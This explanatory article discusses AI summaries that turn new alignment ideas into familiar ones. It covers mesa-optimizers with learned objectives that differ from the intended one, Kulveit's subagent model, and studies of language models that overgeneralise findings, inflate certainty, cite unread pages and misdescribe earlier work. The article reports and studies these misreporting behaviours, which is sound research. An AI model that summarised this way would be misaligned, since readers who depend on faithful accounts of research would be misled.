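# AI summaries that make new alignment research sound like familiar ideas

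## What does it mean for a summary to replace a new idea with a familiar one?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, has described a misreading he thinks is common in the field. When an author describes an AI system made up of "subagents", which are parts with their own, possibly conflicting goals, readers mistake this for the better-known idea of "mesa-optimizers", which are trained models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. Readers then overlook the conflict between the parts and think of a single system that may have a single wrong goal, which is a different problem and calls for different work.

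Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term mesa-optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The learning algorithm that trains a neural network is an optimizer in this sense. The network it produces usually isn't, but training could produce a network that runs its own search, called a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is whatever happened to go with good performance in training, and nobody writes it down. In their toy example, an agent in a maze earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door it meets in training is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and the developers will find out which only when they put it in a maze with blue doors. The worry is that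 the objective inside the model may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

Kulveit's subagents raise other worries. His fuller account, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), is mostly about people, and he offers it as a best guess from someone with no formal training in cognitive neuroscience. On this account a mind contains many subsystems. Each tracks something, such as hunger or social status, and presses for action when that thing departs from the desired level. What the person does comes out of the interaction between subsystems and need not look like the pursuit of any one goal. That makes trouble for an AI system that is supposed to learn what people want by asking them, because a carefully worded question can give one subagent more say than another. Kulveit also asks what would happen if developers learned such a system of motivations from a human and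 then put it under strong pressure to behave consistently. One possibility he raises is that a single subagent takes control and wipes out the others. A reader who has filed all this under mesa-optimizers has little reason to ask either question, since on that reading there is only one objective to ask about. (Programmers also use "subagent" for the helpers that a coding agent starts, as Willison (2026) does, which is a separate matter.)

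The confusion runs in both directions. Hubinger and colleagues warn in their paper that "mesa-optimizer" means the whole trained network, not a subsystem or subagent within it. They were guarding against readers who would turn their idea into subagents, while Kulveit mainly complains about the opposite mistake. Kulveit's account appeared six months before the paper on mesa-optimizers, so readers can fall back on an idea that is newer than the one they are reading about, as long as they know it better.

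No one knows how often this happens among researchers. Kulveit guesses that only a minority of them hold coherent versions of all the overlapping ideas in this area, but he gives no count. At least one reader who replied to him did not recognise most of his other examples.

### Rounding as a habit of mind

In 2025 Kulveit named the habit a conceptual rounding error, in which someone meets an idea that partly overlaps with a familiar one and mentally simplifies it into the familiar one. Similarly, a person who rounds 3.6 to 4 has a number that is easier to handle but no longer knows whether the original was above or below 4.

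Kulveit regards compression as necessary for thought, because the world is complicated, attention is limited, and keeping similar ideas apart takes effort. Someone choosing where to have lunch loses nothing by thinking of a Southeast Asian fusion restaurant as "the Thai place". Rounding one idea to another becomes an error when the lost difference matters for what the person is trying to do. He thinks that in alignment, where people reason about complex systems, small losses of this kind can build up into serious confusion.

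An earlier version of this idea appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Cached Thoughts*. Most neurons fire only 10 to 20 times a second, so the brain doesn't have time to work everything out afresh. Yudkowsky guesses that it mostly stores the results of earlier work and looks them up, as a programmer would do with slow processors. His example is a man who wants to remove a chimney and remembers a neighbour's tip to knock out the fireplace, let the bricks drop, and repeat. The man would probably have seen the flaw if the plan had been his own, but he didn't check it because it came to him as a finished answer. This account of the brain is a guess supported by anecdotes, and Yudkowsky presents it as one.

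In Yudkowsky's cases, a person repeats a stored conclusion without examining it, whereas in Kulveit's, the person mistakes the concept on the page for one they already know, so even careful reasoning will be about the wrong concept. Rounding is also hard to notice in oneself. One of Kulveit's readers pointed out that someone who has rounded off an idea does not feel they have met anything new, so nothing prompts them to look again.

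### The case for lumping ideas together

Another reader defended rounding new ideas to familiar ones, arguing that many supposedly distinct ideas seem distinct only to the people who proposed them, and that lumping them together helps everyone else. On this view, an honest author can either define the idea precisely enough that anyone can see why it isn't the familiar one, or admit that it is still vague, in which case rounding does little harm because the idea had no clear boundary.

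An idea presented as new is sometimes a familiar one. Researchers do invent the same thing independently under different names, and a catchy new term can help a career. "How is this new?" is a standard question in peer review. The mesa-optimizer cluster includes a case that could go either way. Hubinger and colleagues mention an earlier framework of "optimization daemons", which they consider potentially misleading and hope to replace with their own. Kulveit lists optimization demons as a separate idea, about optimizers that arise in any dynamical system under strong optimisation pressure. A summary that treated the two as one would partly follow Hubinger and colleagues, but Kulveit would call it rounding.

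The reply in the same discussion was that important concepts often exist before anyone can define them. People can give examples and sense that they belong together without knowing what they have in common. If they have to define the concept too early, they may settle on a definition that misses what they were pointing at. The main example was scurvy. Sailors knew that citrus fruit cured it, and a popular theory credited the acid, although James Lind had shown that acids such as vinegar did not work. The Royal Navy later switched from Sicilian lemons to West Indian limes, which people thought were more acidic and so more effective. Limes contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy came back. The full history is more complicated (copper piping degraded the juice, and faster steamships hid the problem by shortening voyages), and the person who raised the example warned that the short version might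 not be fully accurate. Still, it is a counterexample to the claim that a vague idea has no content to lose, because treating "citrus" as "acid" did harm even though nobody at the time could have defined vitamin C.

A distinguishing claim is a statement in a paper that is true of the paper's idea and false of the familiar idea it resembles. If a paper contains one, a reader can check whether a summary kept it. If a paper contains none, people who defend rounding new ideas to familiar ones are right about that paper, and a summary that uses the familiar description has left out nothing the author wrote. This test doesn't settle whether the distinction is important. A referee who thinks it trivial can argue the point with the author, but someone who reads only a summary that omits the distinction won't learn that there is anything to dispute.

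The scurvy case also shows a limit of the test. Some new ideas differ from similar ones in ways their authors can't yet state, and comparing a summary with its source won't reveal that the summary has lost something the source never stated.

### From readers to language models

Kulveit and Yudkowsky were writing about people, whereas a language model is a neural network that has learned patterns from large amounts of text and can generate, translate or summarise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages in making one. In pre-training, which uses the most computing power, the model learns patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training then refines the model's abilities and behaviour, turning a text predictor into an assistant. One common post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people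 rate or compare the model's answers and their judgements serve as the reward.

An AI digest is any account of research that a model writes and someone reads in place of the original, such as a chatbot's summary of an uploaded paper or an automated newsletter. A digest rounds an idea off when the source makes a claim that distinguishes the idea from a familiar one, and the digest describes the familiar one instead. This definition only compares two texts, so it doesn't assume that the model misunderstood the idea, or that it understands anything. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports something close to this in current models, whose answers tend to acknowledge that a question is open while describing related work as having answered most of it.

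Digests also put their readers in a worse position than Kulveit's colleagues. Someone who mistakes a new idea for a familiar one while reading a paper may notice the difference on a second reading, but rereading a digest that omits the difference won't reveal it.

### Four faults a summary can have

Rounding is easy to confuse with better-known faults, and the remedies are different, so it helps to separate them.

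A summary can contain statements that nothing in the source supports, which are usually called hallucinations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines hallucination to include misleading as well as inaccurate information, which is broad enough to cover every fault described here. A summary overgeneralises when it draws a broader conclusion than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) describe how language models summarising science can do this by omitting details that limit the scope of a finding, which makes it seem to apply more widely than the study warrants. A summary can also change the framing, meaning what is stressed and what is left out, so that the same facts lead a reader to a different judgement. Rounding is describing a new idea as a familiar one that it only partly overlaps with, which loses the difference between them.

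An invented example shows how they come apart. Suppose a paper contains this sentence:

> In two of our five small models, training produced goals we had not specified, as earlier work on mesa-optimizers warned it might. In each of these models, two such goals conflicted, and the model's answers depended on which one prevailed.

Here are four ways a summary could get it wrong.

| Fault | Altered version | What changed |
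|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | In two of five small models, training produced two conflicting goals that the researchers had not specified, and further training removed the conflict. | The source mentions no further training. |
| Overgeneralisation | Training gives AI models conflicting goals, and a model's answers depend on which goal prevails. | Two small models have become AI models in general. |
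| Changed framing | Most of the small models acquired no unspecified goals. In the other two, a pair of such goals was in conflict, and the answers depended on which one prevailed. | The facts are the same, but the reassuring ones now come first. |
| Rounding | In two of five small models, though not in the other three, training produced goals that the researchers had not specified, as earlier work on mesa-optimizers warned it might. | The conflict between the goals is gone. |

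The paper supports every clause of the rounded version. The numbers are right, the summary still mentions the three models without such goals, and the reference to earlier work comes from the paper. A summary is usually called "faithful" if it states only what its source supports and keeps the source's qualifications, and this one does both. But a reader who knows about mesa-optimizers will take it as more evidence for something they already believed, and will not learn that the models' answers depended on a contest between two goals.

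The rounded summary in the last row drops the only part of the finding that separates it from the familiar idea. What it keeps would serve equally well as a summary of a paper about ordinary mesa-optimizers. Every summary leaves things out, but an ordinary omission would only have made this one less complete. For example, if it had dropped the number of models and kept the conflict, nobody would have mistaken the finding for the familiar idea.

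The line between rounding and framing is less sharp, because framing also works by leaving things out. The rough difference is in what the reader gets wrong. After a change of framing, the reader knows what the researchers found but may be too calm or too alarmed about it, whereas after rounding, the reader may be exactly as concerned as the researchers were, but about a different finding.

Real summaries can combine these faults. If the summary in the last row of the table also said that the study "confirms" the mesa-optimizer account, it would contain an invented fact as well as rounding. A reader could catch the invented fact by searching the paper for the confirmation and not finding it. To catch the rounding, the reader would have to start from the paper and look for what the summary had left out.

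## Do language models broaden the findings they summarise?

Researchers have measured overgeneralisation much more thoroughly than the rounding of new ideas to familiar ones. In the largest test, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether the conclusions in 4,900 summaries from 10 language models were broader than those in the original texts.

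The models summarised 200 abstracts and 100 full-length articles. Half of the abstracts came from four leading medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and half from four journals that also cover other sciences, such as *Nature*. The articles all reported clinical studies, and each had a matching summary in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest that medical experts write for clinicians. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024, when the study began. Peters and Chin-Yee added six newer ones in March 2025.

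One of the abstracts concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, "was superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It listed the two weekly doses tested, described the patients' other treatment, and reported that the drug had no effect on body mass index. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with type 2 diabetes.

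That sentence contains two of the three shifts the coders looked for. It moves from the past tense, which reports what happened in one trial, to the present tense. It also turns a limited claim into a generic, which is a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". A generic leaves open whether the drug works for some, most or all patients. The third shift is from description to recommendation. For example, another abstract described its findings as having "immediate implications for government communicators", and Claude 2's summary said that communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs".

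A text counted as broad if it made at least one claim of these kinds. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of the texts and mostly agreed with the first two researchers.

### The results by model

With all the models and prompts combined, a summary had twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion that an abstract had. The medical abstracts show the differences between models best, because only 20 of the 100 had a broad conclusion to begin with. These are the counts when the prompt simply asked for a summary:

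| Text | Group | Broad conclusions per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | | 20 |
| Claude 2 | older | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | newer | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | older | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | newer | 40 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | newer | 41 |
| DeepSeek | newer | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | older | 50 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | older | 51 |
| ChatGPT-4o | newer | 65 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | newer | 89 |

The paper's best-known figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. Each percentage is the number of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the 20 abstracts that already had one, so DeepSeek's 46 broad summaries give 26%. The 73% comes from LLaMA 3.3 under a prompt that told it to avoid inaccuracies, which increased overgeneralisation in most models.

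None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using Claude to summarise science. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 summaries with broad conclusions, twice the number in the originals, and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41. Peters and Chin-Yee list ChatGPT-4.5, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the six models that overgeneralised, because ChatGPT-4.5's p-value was 0.047, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and Claude's was 0.064. A p-value measures how easily chance alone could produce such a difference. Their methods section sets a stricter cut-off of 0.025, which neither model meets.

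They also report that newer models did worse than older ones, with ChatGPT-4.5 as an exception. This pattern holds better within each company's models than across companies. LLaMA went from 51 to 89 and Claude from 19 to 31 to 40, but DeepSeek did slightly better on this prompt than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

### When is a broader claim a mistake?

Peters and Chin-Yee judged each summary against the wording of its source. They acknowledge that they didn't assess whether the evidence warranted the broader claims. Some of the treatments described as effective in the summaries may well be effective.

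In the essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts the counts but doubts that they show a distortion of the science. An abstract is one of the most cautious parts of a paper. In their discussion sections, scientists routinely go further, connecting a result to earlier work and explaining why it might matter, and readers expect a summary to do some of this too. If the abstract is the standard, every such step counts as an error, and the coding cannot separate an exaggeration from a reasonable inference. Grawitch concludes that Peters and Chin-Yee measured how faithfully the summaries followed a text.

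The complaint about abstracts does not apply to the 100 medical articles, which the models summarised from the full text. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were still 6.72 times as high for those summaries as for the articles themselves.

Peters and Chin-Yee agree that broad claims can be warranted and can make science easier to follow. But they reply that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get its conclusions, since its authors may have avoided a broader claim for lack of evidence. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters adds that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until someone notices that the meaning has changed. Both sides have a case, because they have different readers in mind. A patient who wants to know whether a drug works may be better served by a sensible inference than by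 the exact wording of one abstract, but a researcher who wants to know what a new paper claims needs the paper's own wording or something close to it.

The rule about tense is harder to defend. One abstract said that bariatric surgery "was associated with" a lower incidence of certain cancers among adults with obesity, compared with no surgery. DeepSeek's summary kept the population and the comparison but changed "was" to "is". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a shift to a generic and count it the same as the dulaglutide summary, which left out the doses, the duration and the effect on body mass index.

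Changes in tense may account for most of the headline figures. For the four older models, the paper gives the number of summaries that gained a broad conclusion when the abstract had none, and the number that moved from past to present tense. The two numbers are identical for every model and prompt (for GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt, both are 41 out of 200), partly because a generic is by definition in the present tense. It's therefore impossible to tell from the headline figures how many summaries changed more than the verb. The paper has no such breakdown for the newer models.

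In a Utrecht University press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee defends the rule by arguing that "the treatment is effective" can make a result seem to apply more widely than "the treatment was effective in this study". Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers notice the difference in *Generics in science communication*. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals and wrote each in three forms: as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They asked 432 people, 240 with advanced degrees, to rate on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was.

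On average, participants judged that the past-tense versions applied less widely than the generics, by about a third of a point. Laypeople saw a smaller difference than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. So a summary that changes "was" to "is" deprives experts in the field of information, while laypeople are likely to overgeneralise from either version.

Peters and colleagues also put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. Both models rated the generics as more widely applicable and much more credible than laypeople did (in ChatGPT-5's case, about one point more credible). Psychologists and biomedical researchers gave lower ratings than laypeople on both scales. Peters and colleagues then asked which wording would best report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Of the people who made a choice, 6% picked the bare generic and 64% picked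 "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 picked the generic in 52% of its answers, and one of its explanations was that hedging could "dilute the message". DeepSeek picked it in 4%, even though it gave the highest ratings of any group for how widely generics apply, so a model's ratings may not reliably predict how it writes.

### Which human writers are the fair comparison?

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the NEJM Journal Watch summaries with ones by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The odds that a model's summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, the models' share would have been about 76%, nearly twice as high.

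The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but these experts were writing for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that people who write for press offices or marketing departments have more reason to exaggerate. Coverage of their own study supports this. Live Science reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, although the comparison with experts included no Llama model. Utrecht University's press release opens with the claim that chatbots produce inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases, although the researchers measured how broad the conclusions were, not whether they were accurate.

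A team at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science*, has tried a similar comparison. The team writes short briefs on new papers for reporters. In 2023 it began a year-long trial in which ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of ChatGPT, wrote briefs on papers the team had already covered. The papers came from all six *Science* journals, according to NASW, an association of science writers. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the trial, describes it in The Last Word on Nothing's interview *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases* (2025).

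For each paper, the team used three prompts, ranging from a request for a general summary to one based on the team's own template. The staff writer who had covered the paper then scored the summaries on how compelling they were and whether the team could have used them. Besides workload, Eisenstadt's reason for using these writers is that someone who hasn't read the paper won't notice when a summary leaves out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. The writers were well placed to spot such omissions, but their scores may still have been biased, because they knew which version was their own and were judging a possible replacement for themselves.

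One paper reported a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia. The correlation disappeared in adulthood. ChatGPT's headline was "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". Eisenstadt says that mistakes like this came up a few times, and that an editor would have had to read the whole study to catch them. ChatGPT did better with review articles and commentaries, which she attributes to a person having already interpreted the research. The team decided not to use ChatGPT. The trial is one team's judgement of a 2023 chatbot, but the team found broadened claims without counting verb tenses, and presenting a correlation as a cause is clearly a mistake.

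### Models from 2026

All the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now out of date, and no one appears to have repeated their analysis on 2026 models. Grawitch used their three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper. He did not reliably see the same kinds of generalisation, but he offers this only as an anecdote. Two larger studies have measured something similar.

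Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, examined whether language models make findings sound more certain, such as by changing "may" to "is". They gave models 397 sentences from scientific papers to paraphrase or rewrite for *The New York Times*. Another model judged which version sounded more certain, and it agreed more closely with the consensus of human raters than the average rater did.

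On the newspaper task, Gemini 3.5 Flash made 50% of the findings sound more certain and 20% less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 made 32% sound more certain and 24% less. GPT-5.4 more often made findings sound less certain (31%) than more certain (15%). Real news reports of the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, well below the rate for any of these models, though Belem and colleagues caution that this is not a controlled comparison.

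Belem and colleagues also tested five smaller or older models on 500 whole abstracts, which is closer to what Peters and Chin-Yee did. When the models summarised, paraphrased or simplified the abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims, raising it between 3 and 11 times as often as they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest ratio of increases to decreases, so Claude's good results in 2025 do not carry over to this measure. Belem and colleagues have not fully checked their method for whole abstracts against human judgements, and call these results initial evidence.

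In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Their measure comes closer to what Grawitch wanted because it compares a conclusion with evidence instead of with the wording of an abstract. For each main conclusion in a report, they collected passages from the cited documents that supported, limited or contradicted it. A model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence on a scale from 1 to 5, and they treated conclusions scoring 3 or more as materially misleading.

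On ResearcherBench, a set of research questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, just over half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One recurring fault, which Peters and Chin-Yee described, is to present a result from a particular set-up as a general conclusion, without its conditions. The exact percentages are uncertain, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more.

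These systems often hadn't read the pages they cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of them. But when Singha Roy and colleagues gave it the full documents, half of its conclusions still scored 3 or more, so unread sources explain only part of the problem. Writing a report from many documents is also harder than summarising one paper, so the percentages for single papers could be quite different.

Current models still state claims more broadly or more firmly than their sources do. Peters and Chin-Yee reported that this was getting worse, but no one can say whether that trend has continued, because the extent varies widely between models and tasks and later measures differ too much from theirs.

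### Broader claims and familiar ones

The dulaglutide summary shows how dropping qualifications can lead to rounding. Dulaglutide belongs to the same class of drugs as semaglutide (Ozempic), which many people associate with weight loss. In this trial it improved blood sugar but didn't affect body mass index, the result most likely to surprise someone who knows those drugs. LLaMA's summary left out the body mass index result, the doses and the 26-week period, so it described a drug that does what readers would expect.

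The coding did not pick this up. The summary would have counted as broad even if it had mentioned body mass index, because it was in the present tense. A summary that said only that dulaglutide was superior to placebo over 26 weeks in the youths studied would have counted as faithful, although it would also have left out the surprising part.

Broadening a claim can also make it sound less familiar. ChatGPT's headline about schizophrenia, for example, made the paper sound more startling than it was. But a paper's qualifications often contain what separates a new result from an old one, so a model that drops them probably also drops claims that distinguish the result. Peters and Chin-Yee's figures don't measure how often that happens, because the coders recorded whether a conclusion had become broader and did not compare it with what readers already believed.

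## Do language models make new research sound already done?

Guy Zyskind, of the University of Miami, tested a problem closer to rounding than the one Peters and Chin-Yee tested. For *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind asked language models whether anyone had studied research questions that nobody had answered yet, and examined how the models described earlier work.

One research question was whether a language model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share in a conversation. Asked whether this had already been studied, GPT-6-Sol, an OpenAI model, answered "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open" and cited a paper on simulating users' privacy decisions. That paper covered other privacy settings and used a much longer history for each user. In a separate session, Zyskind gave the same model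 the same evidence and asked for a yes or no. This time it answered that the question was unstudied, with a 30% chance that an earlier study existed.

### An ordinary answer and a yes or no

The main test used 40 questions from the highest-rated papers at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. The papers came out after the models' training, and Zyskind removed any new names introduced in the papers. The models could search for papers from before the submission deadline, but not for the paper each question came from.

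Each model answered every question twice, in fresh sessions. In the ordinary version, a user about to start a research project asked whether anyone had already studied the question. The other version gave the model the papers it had found the first time and required a YES or NO answer with a probability.

Two models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, then sorted the ordinary answers into three groups without being shown which system had written them. An answer counted as "studied" if it said that someone had studied the question. It counted as "open" if it said that nobody had and its account of earlier work was consistent with that. The rest counted as "hedged". Most of these acknowledged that the question was open but said that related work had already covered most of it.

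The reporting gap is the difference between two shares, in percentage points:

> reporting gap = 100 × [Pr(J = NO) − Pr(C = open)]

J is the yes-or-no judgement and C is the group the ordinary answer fell into. GPT-6-Astra answered NO to 39 of the 40 questions (98%), but only 3 of its ordinary answers (8%) counted as open, a difference of 90 points. So on at least 36 questions, Astra gave the right answer when it had to choose yes or no, but did not give it plainly in its ordinary answer.

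| Model | Judged unstudied (%) | Plainly called open (%) | Reporting gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 98 | 8 | 90 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 100 | 38 | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 35 | 57 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98 | 68 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 48 | 30 |

A model can have a small gap without giving clear answers. Opus called far fewer questions open than Luna and Sonnet did, but its gap is the same because it also wrongly judged about a fifth of them to be studied.

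Astra's 90-point gap is the extreme case, and part of it comes from Astra's own searches. When all six models worked from the same lists of papers, Astra plainly called 30% of the questions open. Across the six models, 92% of the questions were judged unstudied and 52% were plainly called open, a gap of 40 points. The wording of the request also affects the gap. Of the phrasings Zyskind tried on Astra and Sonnet, "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gaps, 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet.

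The models were much clearer about questions that someone had already answered. When Zyskind supplied the paper that answered the question, between 88 and 100% of each model's ordinary answers included a plain statement that the question had been studied. The models were therefore not vague about every question.

Some of the gap could reflect reasonable uncertainty. A model that estimates a 30% chance that an earlier study exists has to answer NO when the only choices are YES and NO, but its ordinary answer could reasonably sound less sure. Zyskind therefore looked at 210 ordinary answers to other open questions where the model had put that chance at 10% or less. Of these, 127 still suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question.

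### Papers that seem closer than they are

These other questions came mostly from what Zyskind calls ladders. Each ladder starts with a question that a published paper answers. Zyskind then changed one or two core parts of the question (the task or setting, the method, the outcome or the study design) or moved it to a distant field. As an invented example, suppose the original question is whether feedback from a chatbot improves students' essays. Changing one part might give the question of whether feedback from a chatbot improves students' confidence, and changing two might give the question of whether feedback from classmates does. Zyskind kept an altered question only if searches found no paper that answered it.

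The ladders make it possible to check what a model says about the papers it cites. Zyskind uses the term "near-match claim" for a model's claim that a paper settles the question or differs from the question in only one core part. The claim is wrong if a separate reading of the paper finds several differences.

On the 40 conference questions, 34 of 43 near-match claims were wrong. When the models checked the cited papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of those 34. On the ladders, Astra, Luna and Sonnet made 138 wrong claims about questions with two changed parts or from a distant field, and rejected 120 of them on checking. They kept 230 of 245 correct claims about questions with one changed part, so they weren't rejecting everything. Zyskind could build much clearer answers from the models' own judgements and checks.

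Of the 138 wrong claims, 109 concerned the paper Zyskind had used to build the question. When that paper differed from the altered question in several core parts, the models still presented it as a near match 48% of the time, compared with 6% for other papers that differed as much. So the models mostly overstated the paper that most resembled the question, which is also the one a reader would be most likely to confuse with it.

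Depending on the model, between 58 and 90% of these wrong claims appeared in answers that acknowledged the question was open. A researcher could therefore correctly conclude that the question is open but still be wrong about what the earlier paper had done. Zyskind cites a similar result from Nov-Gauge (2026), a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that tests how well models assess the novelty of papers. Models gave unsupported explanations of the overlap with earlier work even when they judged the overlap correctly.

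GPT-6-Astra did the separate reading that decided which claims were wrong, although it was also one of the models being tested. Leaving out Astra's own answers makes little difference, because the other models rejected 25 of their 28 wrong claims about the conference questions. The exact error rate is less certain. When the models worked from the same lists of papers, 26 of 38 near-match claims were wrong, with a confidence interval of 38 to 100%.

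### What happens when the closest paper is missing

To test whether one similar paper was causing the hedging, Zyskind gave the models open ladder questions, each with the paper behind the question and three others on the same topic. When Zyskind replaced only the paper behind the question with another on the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. The share of yes-or-no answers that judged the question unstudied changed little, from 97% to 91%.

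The drop in the average came mostly from the OpenAI models. Hedging fell by about 50 points in each of them. Among the Anthropic models, it fell by only 12 points in Sonnet and 5 in Fable, and rose by 2 in Opus. One likely reason is that the Anthropic models could name most of the missing papers from memory. Replacing a paper cut hedging by 47 points when the model could not name it, and by 14 when the model could. Among ordinary answers written without the closest paper, 81% of those that mentioned it anyway hedged, compared with 17% of the others.

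If this holds for alignment research, a model that has learned the well-known mesa-optimizer paper can compare a new idea with it unprompted, even if the paper isn't in its search results. This is an inference, because Zyskind didn't test alignment papers separately.

On the real conference questions, the closest paper mattered less. When Zyskind removed it from the list, 43% of answers were still hedged, compared with 55% when a less related paper was removed. Something else must cause most of the hedging there, and the plausibility of the questions may be one cause. Zyskind also combined real technical terms into questions that nobody had studied. The models' answers implied an earlier study for 1% of the nonsensical questions, 7% of the far-fetched ones and 19% of the plausible ones, even though the models separately classified nearly all of them as unstudied.

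A model may also count the new paper itself as earlier work. Zyskind tested models on ideas from papers submitted to the 2022 and 2023 ICLR machine learning conferences, and told them to answer as of the submission deadline. The models called 58% of the ideas that reviewers had found most novel "studied", but only 28% of the least novel. They also seemed to recognise 72% of the most novel ideas and 33% of the least novel, so they may have been counting the papers that proposed those ideas. This is a good reason to use papers from after a model's training, as Zyskind did in the main test.

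### Why better models have larger gaps

Across 22 models, more capable models tended to have larger reporting gaps. The correlation between the gap and capability, measured by a public index of benchmark scores, was +0.81, where +1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both.

The formula could produce some of this pattern. More capable models judge more questions correctly, which raises the first term, and some older models called so many open questions studied that their gap was negative. But the second term also changed. On the conference questions, the share of answers that plainly said "open" fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.75. More capable models were therefore less likely to describe a question as open, even though they were better at recognising that it was. The strength of the pattern is uncertain, because the correlation between capability and the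 gap among the 16 current models was +0.59, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.89.

Many known faults of language models, by contrast, have faded over time. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models and concluded that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared by September 2026. Most of those were failures of capability, such as miscounting letters or making up references. The findings that lasted were mostly about preferences and judgement. Describing earlier work also takes judgement, so Zyskind's result may last too, but it's only weeks old and nobody has tracked it over time.

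### Asking models whether an idea is novel

The yes-or-no judgements in Zyskind's study were accurate, but asking a model directly whether a paper is novel is much less reliable. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They collected 154 highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed, and 145 rejected papers whose originality most reviewers disputed and none praised. The models saw only the abstracts, without experimental results, and had to decide whether each idea was novel enough for a leading conference.

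These papers came from opposite ends of the scale, so the task should have been easy. Sternlicht and colleagues publish a score for each of the two classes, and the following counts can be worked out from the scores:

| Judge | Original papers called not novel (of 154) | Unoriginal papers called novel (of 145) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 with five related abstracts | 67 | 13 |
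| GPT-5.4 inside the AI-Scientist tool | 126 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 inside the Idea Novelty Checker tool | 10 | 113 |

GPT-5.4 on its own dismissed more than half of the papers whose reviewers agreed that they were original. But the same model accepted nearly everything in the last row of the table, which weakens the case that models make new work sound old. Opus 4.6 wrongly dismissed and wrongly accepted papers about equally often. The instructions explain some of the severity, since they warned the judge against giving credit for routine combinations of known methods. GPT-5.4's overall score rose by 10 points without these warnings.

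Even small changes in wording could reverse a verdict. In another test, the models compared pairs that each contained one of the 154 original papers and an idea written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Sternlicht and colleagues assumed was less novel. A computer science professor who judged 30 of the pairs blind preferred the human idea every time. When the prompt said that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, GPT-5.4 picked the human idea in about 94% of pairs. When the prompt just asked which idea was novel, it picked the human idea in about 41%. The two prompts led to different verdicts on more than half of the pairs, so GPT-5.4 must often have been wrong under one prompt or the other, even if the human ideas weren't always more novel.

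Models in Zyskind's data were better at estimating whether a question had been studied than at grading its novelty. Zyskind took 40 studied questions and an open version of each, gave models only papers on the same topic, and asked for both a probability of earlier study and a novelty grade from 1 to 5. For a studied and an open question picked at random, the probabilities put the two in the right order 84% of the time, and the grades did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. This is partly because novelty depends not only on the fact of whether anyone has answered the question but also on how large a difference has to be before it counts, and the models have no stable standard for that.

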